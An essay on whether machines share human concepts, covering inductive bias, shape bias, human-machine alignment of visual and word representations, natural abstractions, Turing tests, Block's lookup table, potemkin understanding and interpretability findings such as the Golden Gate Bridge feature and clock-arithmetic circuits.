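In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, such as 1 January 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two claims disagree about emeralds that nobody examines before 2050. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date, but Goodman pointed out that people who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

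W. V. Quine argued in 1969 that people expect emeralds to be green because two green things seem more alike to them than a green thing and a blue one. He thought some such sense of similarity must be innate. A child who learns "yellow" from examples must already find some things more alike than others, or the child could not use those examples to judge a new case.

Four yes/no features are enough to show how much depends on this sense of similarity.

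| Animal | Fish-shaped | Lives in the sea | Suckles its young | Breathes air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shark | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cow | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If we measure the distance between two animals by counting the features on which they differ, the dolphin is at distance 2 from both the cow and the shark. It differs from the cow on the first two features and from the shark on the last two. If the first two count double, the dolphin is at distance 4 from the cow but still 2 from the shark, so it belongs with the shark. If the last two count double instead, the distances are reversed and it belongs with the cow, even though the animals are the same.

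A learner that considers every possible category and treats them all as equally likely can remember its examples but never generalise from them. Four yes/no features, for example, allow 16 kinds of animal, and since a category can include or leave out each kind, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 categories. Learning that a shark is a fish and a cow isn't rules out all but 16,384 of them, and exactly half of those include the dolphin. More examples would rule out more categories, but the remaining ones would always be evenly split over any kind of animal the learner hadn't met. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made this point in 1980. He used "bias" for anything other than the examples that leads a learner to prefer one generalisation to another.

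Every learner therefore needs a bias, though not necessarily a human one.

### Purposes, bodies and words

How much weight people give to a feature often depends on what they want the category for. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil, because the law required fish oil to pass an inspection. A naturalist testified that whales are not fish, but the jury sided with the oil inspector and counted whale oil as fish oil.

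In 1983, Barsalou studied categories that people make up to suit a goal, such as "things to save from a fire", which might include children, pets, photograph albums and cash. These belong together because people value them and can get them out of the house, even though they don't look or work alike. People agree fairly well about which examples are good ones. In 1985, Barsalou found that the best example of such a category is often the one that best serves the goal, rather than the most average one. For instance, the ideal food to eat on a diet has no calories, although few diet foods are like that.

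Human bodies also affect human concepts. In 1976 Eleanor Rosch and colleagues studied why people usually call something a "chair" rather than "furniture" or a "kitchen chair". They asked people to list the movements they make when they use various objects. People use most chairs in much the same way, but they make hardly any movements common to all furniture, and few extra movements specific to kitchen chairs. Chairs also have similar outlines. Rosch called the level of categories like "chair", between "furniture" and "kitchen chair", the *basic level*. A creature that couldn't sit would have less reason to group armchairs with stools.

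Tools can have the same effect. Edwin Hutchins (1995) describes how traditional navigators in Micronesia track a voyage by imagining that the canoe stays still while a third island, off to one side, moves past beneath the stars. Some Western researchers, used to charts, thought this third island was a refuge for emergencies, but sometimes the island doesn't exist.

In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed young children a small U-shaped object, called it a "dax", and asked which other things were daxes. The children tended to choose things with the same shape, even if they differed in size or material. This *shape bias* helps children learn words like "cup", because cups come in many colours and materials. But it may not be innate. In 2002 Smith and colleagues taught 17-month-olds names for several groups of objects that were alike in shape. The children began to extend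 new names by shape, and outside the laboratory they learned names for objects faster than other children did. If children can acquire the bias by learning words, a machine might be able to learn it from data.

Early image classifiers were biased toward texture rather than shape. Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2019 that when a picture combined the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant, people went by shape about 96% of the time and a standard classifier only 22% of the time. After training on images repainted in random styles, which made texture useless as a clue, the same type of classifier went by shape 81% of the time. In 2023 a much larger Google model reached 87%, although neither it nor the earlier classifiers had ever handled an object.

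### How far machine categories match ours

A more general way to compare people's sense of similarity with a machine's is to show both of them three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used this task to measure the differences and then reduce them in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025).

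They began with an image model and a collection of human odd-one-out choices covering 1,854 objects. Without changing the model itself, they learned a linear transformation of its vectors that made its choices match people's, including how uncertain people were. Such a transformation can stretch some directions and shrink others, much like doubling the weight of a feature in the dolphin example. The adjusted model matched 61.7% of the human choices, and the best possible score was about 67% because people disagree with one another. Much of the information that people use must therefore have been in the model already, with the wrong weights. The researchers then used the adjusted model as a teacher, labelling many new triplets with it and training other image models to match its answers.

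To test the results, they collected choices from 473 people at three levels of difference. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others. Guessing would match the majority 33% of the time.

| The three pictures show | Models before training | Models after training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things from the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
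| Two things from one category and one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The untrained models did worst on broad differences, such as whether a lizard has more in common with a fish or a fern. One placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar colours, textures and backgrounds. After training, it placed them near other animals. The trained models could score higher than a typical person because the right answer was whatever most people had chosen.

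Training also helped the models with other tasks. Given one labelled example of each class, they classified images better in 32 of 40 comparisons. Muttenthaler and colleagues take this as evidence that human-like structure helps a system to generalise. It may, but people chose most of the classes in such tests, so a model that sorts as people do has an advantage. The method also gives each pair of pictures the same similarity in every context, whereas people would group a dog with a photograph album when deciding what to save from a burning house. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) addresses this limitation.

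Language models show a different pattern, matching human categories moderately well but capturing little of how typical people consider each member. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with classic studies from the 1970s, in which people had judged 1,049 items in 34 categories. The researchers grouped the items by the models' vectors and scored how well the groups matched the human categories, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer, and BERT, though far smaller than most of them, reached 0.60. The researchers also tested whether items that people rate as more typical, such as a robin compared with a penguin, were closer to the category name "bird" in the models' vectors. The correlation between closeness and human ratings was below 0.15 for most models of the kind behind chatbots,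 and 0.38 for BERT.

This could mean that models have the right categories with the wrong internal structure, or only that the distance between two word vectors is a poor measure of what a model treats as typical. If asked, a chatbot may well rate robins as more typical birds than penguins. Models also rate the sensory qualities of words better when asked than their unprompted associations suggest. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) repeated the comparison and also broke the models' internal states into simpler features with a network called a sparse autoencoder. Neither method recovered the human ranking of typicality, with correlations around zero for most categories. This confirms the original result but still relies on distances inside the model.

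Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress information more aggressively than people. They score a set of groups with

*L* = *I*(*X*;*C*) + *β* × (average squared distance from each item to the centre of its group),

where *I*(*X*;*C*) is how many bits someone learns about which item it is from being told its group, and *β* sets how much the distances matter. Sorting eight items into two groups of four gives 3 − 2 = 1 bit, for example, and leaving each item in a group of its own gives 3 bits. A lower *L* means that the groups are simpler, tighter or both. The models' groups always scored lower than the human categories, and the researchers conclude that people accept some inefficiency in return for richer and more flexible concepts.

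I doubt that the comparison shows this. The method that formed the models' groups makes those distances small, and it measures them between the models' own vectors. Human categories would therefore score badly even if they were perfectly efficient for someone with a human sense of similarity. Research on colour words supports this doubt. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes how researchers measure the efficiency of colour vocabularies using estimates of how well human eyes tell colours apart. Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues found in 2018 that, by this measure, the colour words of many languages come close to the best possible compression. So "red" looks like an efficient category for creatures with eyes like ours.

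*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) reports that larger models come closer to people's judgements of word meaning, but unevenly across the ten dimensions tested. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) found that models' emotion concepts are further apart than people's, with less variety within each one. Models from different developers also agreed with one another about an emotion more than groups of people did.

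### Biases learned from text

Some human biases appear in language models without anyone intending it. One is what psychologists call the *content effect*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one believes its conclusion. For example, from "all students read" and "some people who read also write essays", many people conclude that some students write essays. This doesn't follow, since the readers who write essays might all be people other than students. If the second statement is "some people who read are professors", far fewer people conclude that some students are professors, although the argument has the same form.

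In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues wrote new problems of several kinds and gave them to people and models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. On arguments like the one about students, people and models did better when the logical answer was also believable. Even among problems of the same type, those that were harder for people tended to be harder for the models.

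They also used the Wason task, in which four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, and participants choose which cards they must turn over to check it. The answer is D and 7, but most people choose D and 3. They do much better if the cards stand for drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. People and most of the models did clearly better with realistic rules. On very simple inferences, neither showed a reliable effect of content on accuracy.

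Those models are old, but researchers still treat the bias as a problem. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition that scored systems by accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)), where CE is the size of the content effect, so any content effect lowered a system's score. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in the same competition, cites a study by Kim and colleagues that traced the effect inside models. They found mechanisms for reasoning about an argument's form regardless of its subject, but these were entangled with the models' knowledge of the world.

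So a system can acquire a human-like bias from text, with no body and no human upbringing. It's less clear how distinctively human this bias is. Believable conclusions are usually true, so any learner that knew a lot about the world and found logic difficult might come to rely on believability when judging arguments.

### Categories that the world supplies

The opposing view is that many concepts don't depend on human biases because the world contains kinds of things whose features occur together. Animals that suckle their young also have warm blood, lungs and a four-chambered heart, so grouping the dolphin with the cow lets someone predict a great deal about its insides. Grouping it with the shark helps predict how it swims but not much else. Any learner trying to predict things about animals therefore has a reason to give more weight to features like lungs and suckling, whatever its own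 body is like.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed this idea into the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its effect on distant things depends almost entirely on a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, because the other details get lost in noise. Wentworth thinks concepts like "tree" also summarise the information that matters at a distance, and that very different minds will therefore tend to find the same ones.

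He and David Lorell have proved a mathematical version. Imagine 2,000 flips of a bent coin, divided into two halves. The coin's chance of landing heads has two properties:

1. Once someone knows it, the first half of the flips tells them nothing more about the second.
2. Either half is enough to work it out quite accurately.

If two agents make the same predictions about the flips, and one uses a quantity with both properties, then any quantity with the first property that the other uses must contain the same information, at least approximately. This holds even if the agents have different bodies and goals. "Oak" comes fairly close to having both properties, since a botanist can identify an oak from its leaves or its acorns, and knowing the species accounts for much of what its leaves and acorns have in common. But the theorem applies only where such quantities exist, and it assumes that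 the agents make the same predictions.

In the mountains of New Guinea, the biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished 137 species of bird, and the local people had names for 136 of them. They had learned about birds by living among them, while he had learned biology in Germany, so the agreement suggests that the categories reflect real differences among the birds. It doesn't show how a different kind of mind would classify them, because Mayr and the New Guineans shared the same human senses and probably much the same sense of similarity.

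Wentworth accepts that values affect which concepts a mind uses. An alien that cared about nothing on the Earth's surface might have no concept of a tree. But he thinks the available concepts are distinct options, not a continuous range of slight variations on "tree". One critic compares concepts to the best 100-colour palette for compressing a photograph of a dog. That palette changes slightly with the dog's angle and with how one measures errors. Wentworth replies that small variations do no harm, because different methods of sorting points into groups still tend to find one of a few groupings.

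That reply works well for trees but less well for cups. In 1973 the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of containers that varied gradually from narrow to wide. They were more willing to call a wide one a bowl if he asked them to imagine it holding mashed potato rather than coffee. There seems to be no natural boundary between cups and bowls, and where people draw one depends partly on what they want to put in the container.

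*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* makes a similar division. It argues that an advanced AI that can already identify dogs and tables will probably keep using much the same features as we do, because there may be no better way to identify them. In physics and mathematics, an AI will probably replace our concepts with more useful ones, as physicists have repeatedly done. Other concepts make sense only given a purpose. For example, nobody would think of treating a small piece of wood as a pawn if the game of chess didn't exist.

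### Whether models are converging

If our categories come from the world rather than from human biases, different AI systems should represent the world more similarly as they improve. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. They see photographs and sentences as partial records of the same reality, so models that learn enough from either should come to represent that reality in similar ways. One reason they give is that fewer internal representations work for many tasks than for a few, so fewer are available to more general models.

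The first comparison, among 78 vision models, found that the better ones were more alike. The second compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, the method lists the 10 pictures nearest to it according to a vision model and the 10 captions nearest to its caption according to a language model. The score is the proportion of picture-caption pairs that the two lists share. Better language models scored higher, even though they had learned from text alone.

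Two studies from 2026 narrow this claim considerably. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that wider and deeper networks can look more similar by chance. They shuffled the pairs so that captions no longer matched pictures, measured the similarity again, and used the results to correct the original scores. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of overall structure, but stayed at about 0.85 on the measure based on shared neighbours. So more capable language models increasingly matched vision models in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

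Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that even the agreement between vision and language models about neighbours depends on the collection of pictures being small. If a collection contains only two cars, both kinds of model will pair them. With millions of pictures, a vision model may match a car to one at the same angle, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make. When the researchers enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or from more than one shared neighbour per list of ten to about one per twelve lists. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored much higher, at 0.35 to 0.62. When the lists grew in proportion to the collection, the score for vision and language stayed stable, so the two kinds of model share broad categories. But they seem to arrange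 the members of each category differently, and longer captions closed only part of the gap.

The agreement about broad categories may be weak evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the models' training data reflects human interests and viewpoints. People wrote the text, and they took most of the photographs, choosing subjects that interested them and shooting from roughly head height. Language models learn our categories directly from our words, and many image models learn from human labels or captions. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds that developers often train large models on overlapping collections of web pages. Two models could therefore agree because each has learned how humans divide up the world, and their agreement would tell us little about how another kind of mind would divide it.

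*Representing Beauty* (2025) answers that models also come to resemble the human brain, which never trained on those collections. But humans produced the data, so models that had learned human categories would be expected to show this resemblance too. Better evidence would come from systems that learned from recordings nobody had selected or labelled, such as deep-sea sonar or readings from sensors unlike human senses. If such a system grouped dolphins with seals and whales and not with sharks, it would be much harder to explain its categories as borrowed from humans.

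### Predicting a bias and having it

A system can know about a bias without sharing it. A biologist who measures how petals reflect ultraviolet light can predict which flowers a bee will treat as alike, even when those flowers look different to the biologist. Similarly, a model that sorts pictures by texture could in principle predict that a child will apply the word "dax" to objects of the same shape. The content effects in language models seem to show that the models have a bias themselves, because they made the mistakes when the task was to reason correctly. A test of shape bias would have to separate having the bias from knowing about it. Researchers could ask a model which objects a child would call daxes, then teach it a new word without mentioning children and see which objects it applied the word to.

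Predicting how people sort things requires a bias, but this bias can be different from the ones being predicted, so the need for bias doesn't show that predicting isn't enough. Someone who tries to learn how people sort things has only a finite number of examples, which fit both the theory that people go by shape and the theory that they go by shape until 2050 and by colour afterwards. To choose between them, the learner needs a bias that favours good theories about people. Similarly, a biologist prefers simple theories about bees without sharing the bee's sense of which petals are alike.

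Having the same bias as other people is still useful. A child who has it can guess what "cup" means from one example, where a learner with other biases might need thousands, and can use the word correctly with less effort. A system that sorts by texture by default may also fail to correct for this when it isn't being asked about people. These are good reasons to want AI systems with human-like biases, but they concern learning and reliability. A detailed model of how people sort cups and bowls might be similar enough to meet Moore's standard of a similar internal representation, though that standard might seem to require more.

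A better objection to relying on prediction is that a system that had learned only which things people call "fish" could never work out that everyone was mistaken. It would be like Hare's amoralist, who uses "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong. If everyone called whales fish, the system would go on calling them fish however much it learned about their lungs and milk. Someone who understands the word can be persuaded that whales aren't fish, because they know what the category is for and which facts about an animal are relevant to it.

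To do that, a system must model people's reasons as well as their judgments, but here too it doesn't need human biases. It would have to know that an oil inspector and an anatomist use the word "fish" for different purposes, and what each would count as a mistake. It could then explain the disagreement in the New York courtroom, even if its own default was to sort animals by skin texture.

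## Whether competent behaviour is enough

A system that could explain why the oil inspector and the anatomist disagreed about whales, and could answer any other question about fish equally well, would have full behavioural competence with the word "fish". Some philosophers think it would understand the word, whatever it was made of and however it worked.

### How people judge each other

Alan Turing gave the classic argument for this view in 1950. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The year before, the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that anyone else thinks, since the only way to be sure would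 be to *be* that person. In practice, people assume that someone who answers sensibly is thinking.

Turing imagined an examiner questioning a machine about a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. When he suggests "a winter's day", it replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss such a machine as an easy contrivance. If these answers are good enough evidence that a student understands the sonnet, anyone who rejects them as evidence that a machine does has to say what the relevant difference is.

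Chatbots can now pass some versions of Turing's game. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, reports that judges in a 2025 experiment there took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The researchers had told the model what sort of person to imitate, and it did much worse without that instruction. Brown University's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026) notes that ChatGPT can write a sonnet on demand but questions whether this fluency amounts to intelligence. The doubt is reasonable, because passing for human in a few minutes of small talk is a different skill from using "pain" or "fish" correctly.

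The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned Turing's idea into a theory of what it is to have a mind. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. The first uses physics. The second relies on the thing's design, as when people expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing how it works. The third, the *intentional stance*, treats the thing as having beliefs and desires and works out what it should do given them. A chess player does this when she assumes that the computer wants to win and has noticed her undefended queen. Dennett held that if this strategy predicts something's behaviour reliably and in enough detail, the thing really does have beliefs, and there is no deeper fact about whether it does.

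Dennett thought that when we attribute beliefs to people, we describe a real pattern in their behaviour rather than a convenient fiction. Suppose Martians could predict the movement of every particle on Earth. A man phones his wife to say he is bringing his boss home for dinner, and she predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle of wine in it. The Martians could make the same prediction only through an enormous calculation, and they would be amazed that she managed it from one phone call. Dennett thought they would be missing the pattern she used. Someone can often predict a chatbot's advice about a burn in a similar way, by asking what a person who understood burns would say. If that works in enough unfamiliar cases, Dennett's view implies that the chatbot understands burns. If the chatbot also makes mistakes that no such person would make, these predictions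 fail, and we lose the reason for crediting it with understanding.

### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026 two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in *Nature* that machines have already met a reasonable version of Turing's standard. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) define general intelligence as strong performance across many domains, including mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. According to Johnson, they sort the evidence into three tiers: adequate conversation; expert performance, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discovery, which few humans achieve. They think the leading models have reached the first two tiers, which is more than we require of a person to consider them generally intelligent.

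The argument is an inference to the best explanation. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the article's point that we infer that people understand from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. A system might pass any one test through a trick, but as it passes more tests of more varied kinds, it gets harder to believe that each success has a separate trick behind it.

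Chen, Belkin and colleagues then answer a series of objections, several of which bear on the requirements for understanding:

- **Bodies.** People would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's paralysis did nothing to diminish his intelligence.
- **Agency.** An oracle that spoke only when someone consulted it, but always answered correctly, would be intelligent without having goals of its own.
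- **World models.** Having a model of the world requires only the ability to say what would happen if things were different.
- **Slow learning.** A chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed a year.

The alien is a good example because it shows that people don't check for a body before crediting something with intelligence. Hawking is a weaker example. He was a student when he became ill, so like the woman who goes blind at forty, he already had years of ordinary experience. In the comments on Daily Nous, Will Conner adds that people who stress embodiment usually mean that intelligence needs feedback from an environment, which Hawking always had. Daniel Story, another commenter, points out that the article starts from the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks humans can do, then sets aside those that involve movement.

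The article also concerns intelligence in general, and a system could be generally intelligent while only partly grasping a particular concept. Chalmers's view of "red" and "painful" allows for this.

### Whether machines deserve the same benefit of the doubt

In a comment on the same page, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that it isn't biased to judge people and machines differently. Shoppers can tell at a glance that the apples in a grocery store grew on trees. If they learned that someone had been filling the shelves with wax apples, a glance would no longer be enough, even though the real apples would look the same. A good answer from a person is strong evidence of understanding partly because we know that the person has a human brain and went to school, whereas we know that engineers trained a chatbot to produce text like ours. This is a good reason to look for more evidence from the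 chatbot, as a shopper could by cutting an apple open, but it doesn't show that no amount of behaviour could be enough.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, similarly objects that it is circular to build a system to give the outward signs of thought and then test it for those signs. This objection applies well to a warm tone or a thoughtful-sounding paragraph, but less well to tasks that someone can check independently. Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

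*Nature* also published replies. In one of them, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we can explain a language model's behaviour without appealing to understanding, because we know that it works by predicting tokens. Vannacci adds that we have no such rival explanation for intelligent behaviour in humans, because nobody fully knows how brains produce it. To show that a machine was intelligent, on this view, one would need behaviour that its known mechanism couldn't fully explain.

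No computer could pass that test, because its mechanism accounts for everything it does. By the same test, if neuroscientists one day explained every human action in terms of cells and chemistry, we would have no need to call anyone intelligent. The neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation, which Keller and Eisenmann apply to language models, help to show where the argument goes wrong. The levels are the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Engineers know what a model's training rewards and what hardware it runs on, but they mostly don't know the procedures that training has produced. "It predicts the next token" describes the problem, which a system might solve by understanding the text or in some other way.

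*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is a longer version of another reply in *Nature*. It emphasises that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In one study it cites, people and models judged how reliable various news sources were. They often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgement, while the models stayed confident. This difference shows that comparing final verdicts is too crude. Turing's supporters could accept that, because the researchers found the difference by looking at behaviour.

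The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects more to the question than to the answer. It criticises the *Nature* article for moving from "general intelligence" to the industry's term "artificial general intelligence". The philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out on Daily Nous that Turing hardly used the word "intelligence" in his paper.

### A table of every conversation

The best-known objection to judging by behaviour comes from the philosopher Ned Block. In 1981 he imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour, all written in advance by programmers. When someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass an hour-long Turing test, though it only searches a list. Block said it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

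Nobody could build it. If there are 50,000 possible tokens and a conversation is 100 tokens long, the number of possible conversations is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰,

while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's machine could get by with fewer entries, because most strings of tokens are nonsense and it needs only one reply to each thing a user might type. Suppose the user types half the tokens and has just ten sensible choices for each. The table then needs about 10⁵⁰ entries, which is roughly the number of atoms in the Earth, for a conversation of perhaps 75 words. For one twice as long it needs 10¹⁰⁰.

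So a chatbot that handles long and varied conversations can't be a lookup table. A model with a trillion parameters stores about 10¹³ bits, and it has to work out most of its replies from what training has stored in them. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber used similar reasoning in 2007 to defend the Turing test. He argued that if a table large enough to pass a long test couldn't fit in the universe, then passing is evidence that the system has some compact, general way of producing good answers.

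Maudlin replies that the size of the table doesn't matter, and he is right about the meaning of "understanding". Block's machine has the behaviour, and hardly anyone would say that it understands. If it doesn't, understanding can't simply *be* the behaviour, just as being an apple can't simply be looking like one. This holds even though the machine is physically impossible. But Maudlin also says that language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which the table example can't show.

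The intuition that a lookup table lacks understanding doesn't seem to depend on the table's size, although someone who still thinks behaviour is enough could fairly urge caution about intuitions involving a machine bigger than the universe. Few people would say that a much smaller table, covering only conversations about the weather, understands rain. A recorded announcement at a railway station can also be sensible, and people credit the understanding to whoever recorded it.

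The table therefore leaves open whether, in practice, good test results show understanding. There are many kinds of shortcut between storing every answer and understanding the subject, and a system could combine enough of them to do well on most tests.

### High scores without a firm grasp

The most direct evidence of such shortcuts comes from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025). They first explain why exams work for people. An exam covers a tiny part of a subject, but people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake.

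"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" calls a set of questions a *keystone* if no human could answer all of them correctly while misunderstanding the concept. Each interpretation *f* of a concept marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A set *S* is a keystone if any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on *S* agrees with it everywhere. This definition covers only human interpretations, so a model that can misunderstand in other ways might answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. The paper calls this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

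To look for it, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as "slant rhyme" and "sunk cost fallacy". The definitions were right 94% of the time. For the concepts a model had defined correctly, they then asked it to classify examples, write new ones, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. In a separate test, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to classify it as one or the other. The table gives the percentage of errors.

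| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing | Contradicted itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 23 | 29 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 29 | 43 | 36 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 38 | 36 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 | 7 |

In one case GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, wrote one that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't. Someone who understands rhyme would not normally do this.

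The published rates for classifying and self-contradiction are double those above, because Mancoridis and colleagues scaled them so that guessing would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the doubling, but wrongly halves the writing and editing scores as well. Its more serious complaint is that the study has no human comparison group. Students often memorise a definition they can't apply, so a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding even in people.

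Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this and tested the effect of also requiring a model to classify several examples correctly before they credited it with the concept. Performance on further questions improved only modestly. But to pass, a model had to answer ten more questions correctly, and a model with a 90% chance of getting each one right would pass only about a third of the time.

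They also had models write questions related to ones they had already answered correctly, answer them, and grade the answers. The grader was wrong or disagreed about 31% of the time. Some of these failures look more like slips than misunderstandings, including one about degrees of cousinhood, which people also miscount. Claude correctly answered that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but rejected the answer when grading it.

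All of these models are now old, and later ones may do much better. The two that OpenAI had trained to reason step by step contradicted themselves just 8% and 2% of the time, although they were tested only on self-contradiction and the grading task. The study still shows that a good definition from a model is weaker evidence of understanding than one from a person.

Keyon Vafa, one of the researchers, had already shown with other colleagues in 2024 that good performance can conceal a poor model of the world. They trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in New York, and the networks learned to give legal turns almost every time. With a proper map, a network would see the same options for the next turn after any two routes that ended at the same junction, but often the options differed. When the team drew the map implied by the networks' answers, it included impossible streets that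 ran over the tops of others. Closing 1% of the streets cut one network's success from nearly 100% to about 67%. A nearly perfect score on ordinary journeys can therefore be a poor guide to how a system will cope with road closures. These were small networks trained only on directions, so the results don't show what a chatbot knows about New York.

A model called Centaur raised the same doubt about psychology. Its developers trained a Llama language model on more than ten million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They reported in 2025 that it predicted people's choices better than existing theories did, even in some new experiments. That December, Wei Liu and Nai Ding reported that when they replaced the description of a task with an order to choose option A, for example, Centaur tended to keep giving the answers that would have been right for the original task. It had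 apparently learned clues that let it answer without the instructions. But its developers had trained it specifically to predict answers in such experiments, and a general chatbot would probably choose A.

Failures like these can also have more ordinary explanations. In a common test of whether someone can track other people's beliefs, a character finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. GPT-3.5 correctly said that the character would expect chocolate, but often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. Keller and Eisenmann describe later research suggesting that many of these errors came from failing to infer that people can see through a transparent bag. When the researchers spelled that out, models got many more cases right. These errors therefore don't show that the models had no grasp of belief.

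### Looking at how the answer comes about

If behaviour can mislead, we can also look inside the system. Some philosophers think understanding depends on whether the system's internal organisation reflects how the parts of the subject are related, and that it requires neither a body nor a perfect score. They can explain what is wrong with Block's table without appealing to motives or a body, since its entries have no connection to one another.

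*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes three levels of understanding. At the first, a model has an internal state, called a *feature*, that connects the different ways one thing can appear. In Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that became active when the model processed the bridge's name in different languages, descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", and photographs. It was fully active only for that bridge. It also affected the model's behaviour. When the researchers raised the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, the model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

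At the second level, a model connects features to represent facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball. At the third, it replaces a collection of facts with a principle. The clearest example is a small network that learned to add numbers on a dial, as on a clock, where eight hours after six is two. For a long time it only memorised its examples. After further training, it could suddenly do sums it had never seen, and its internal workings had become simpler.

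Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out its method in 2023. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a twelve-hour dial each hour is 30°, so 8 and 6 become 240° and 180°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, or two o'clock. To turn the angle back into a number, the network scores each possible answer *c* by how closely its angle matches, using cos(30° × (8 + 6 − *c*)). The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. The network therefore repeats the calculation on circles that turn at different speeds and adds up the scores. With a second circle that turns five times as fast, the results are:

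| Possible answer | Slow circle | Fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The real network used a bigger dial and more circles, but it worked on the same principle. It gave the right answer for sums outside the training examples, and anyone who knows the method can see why.

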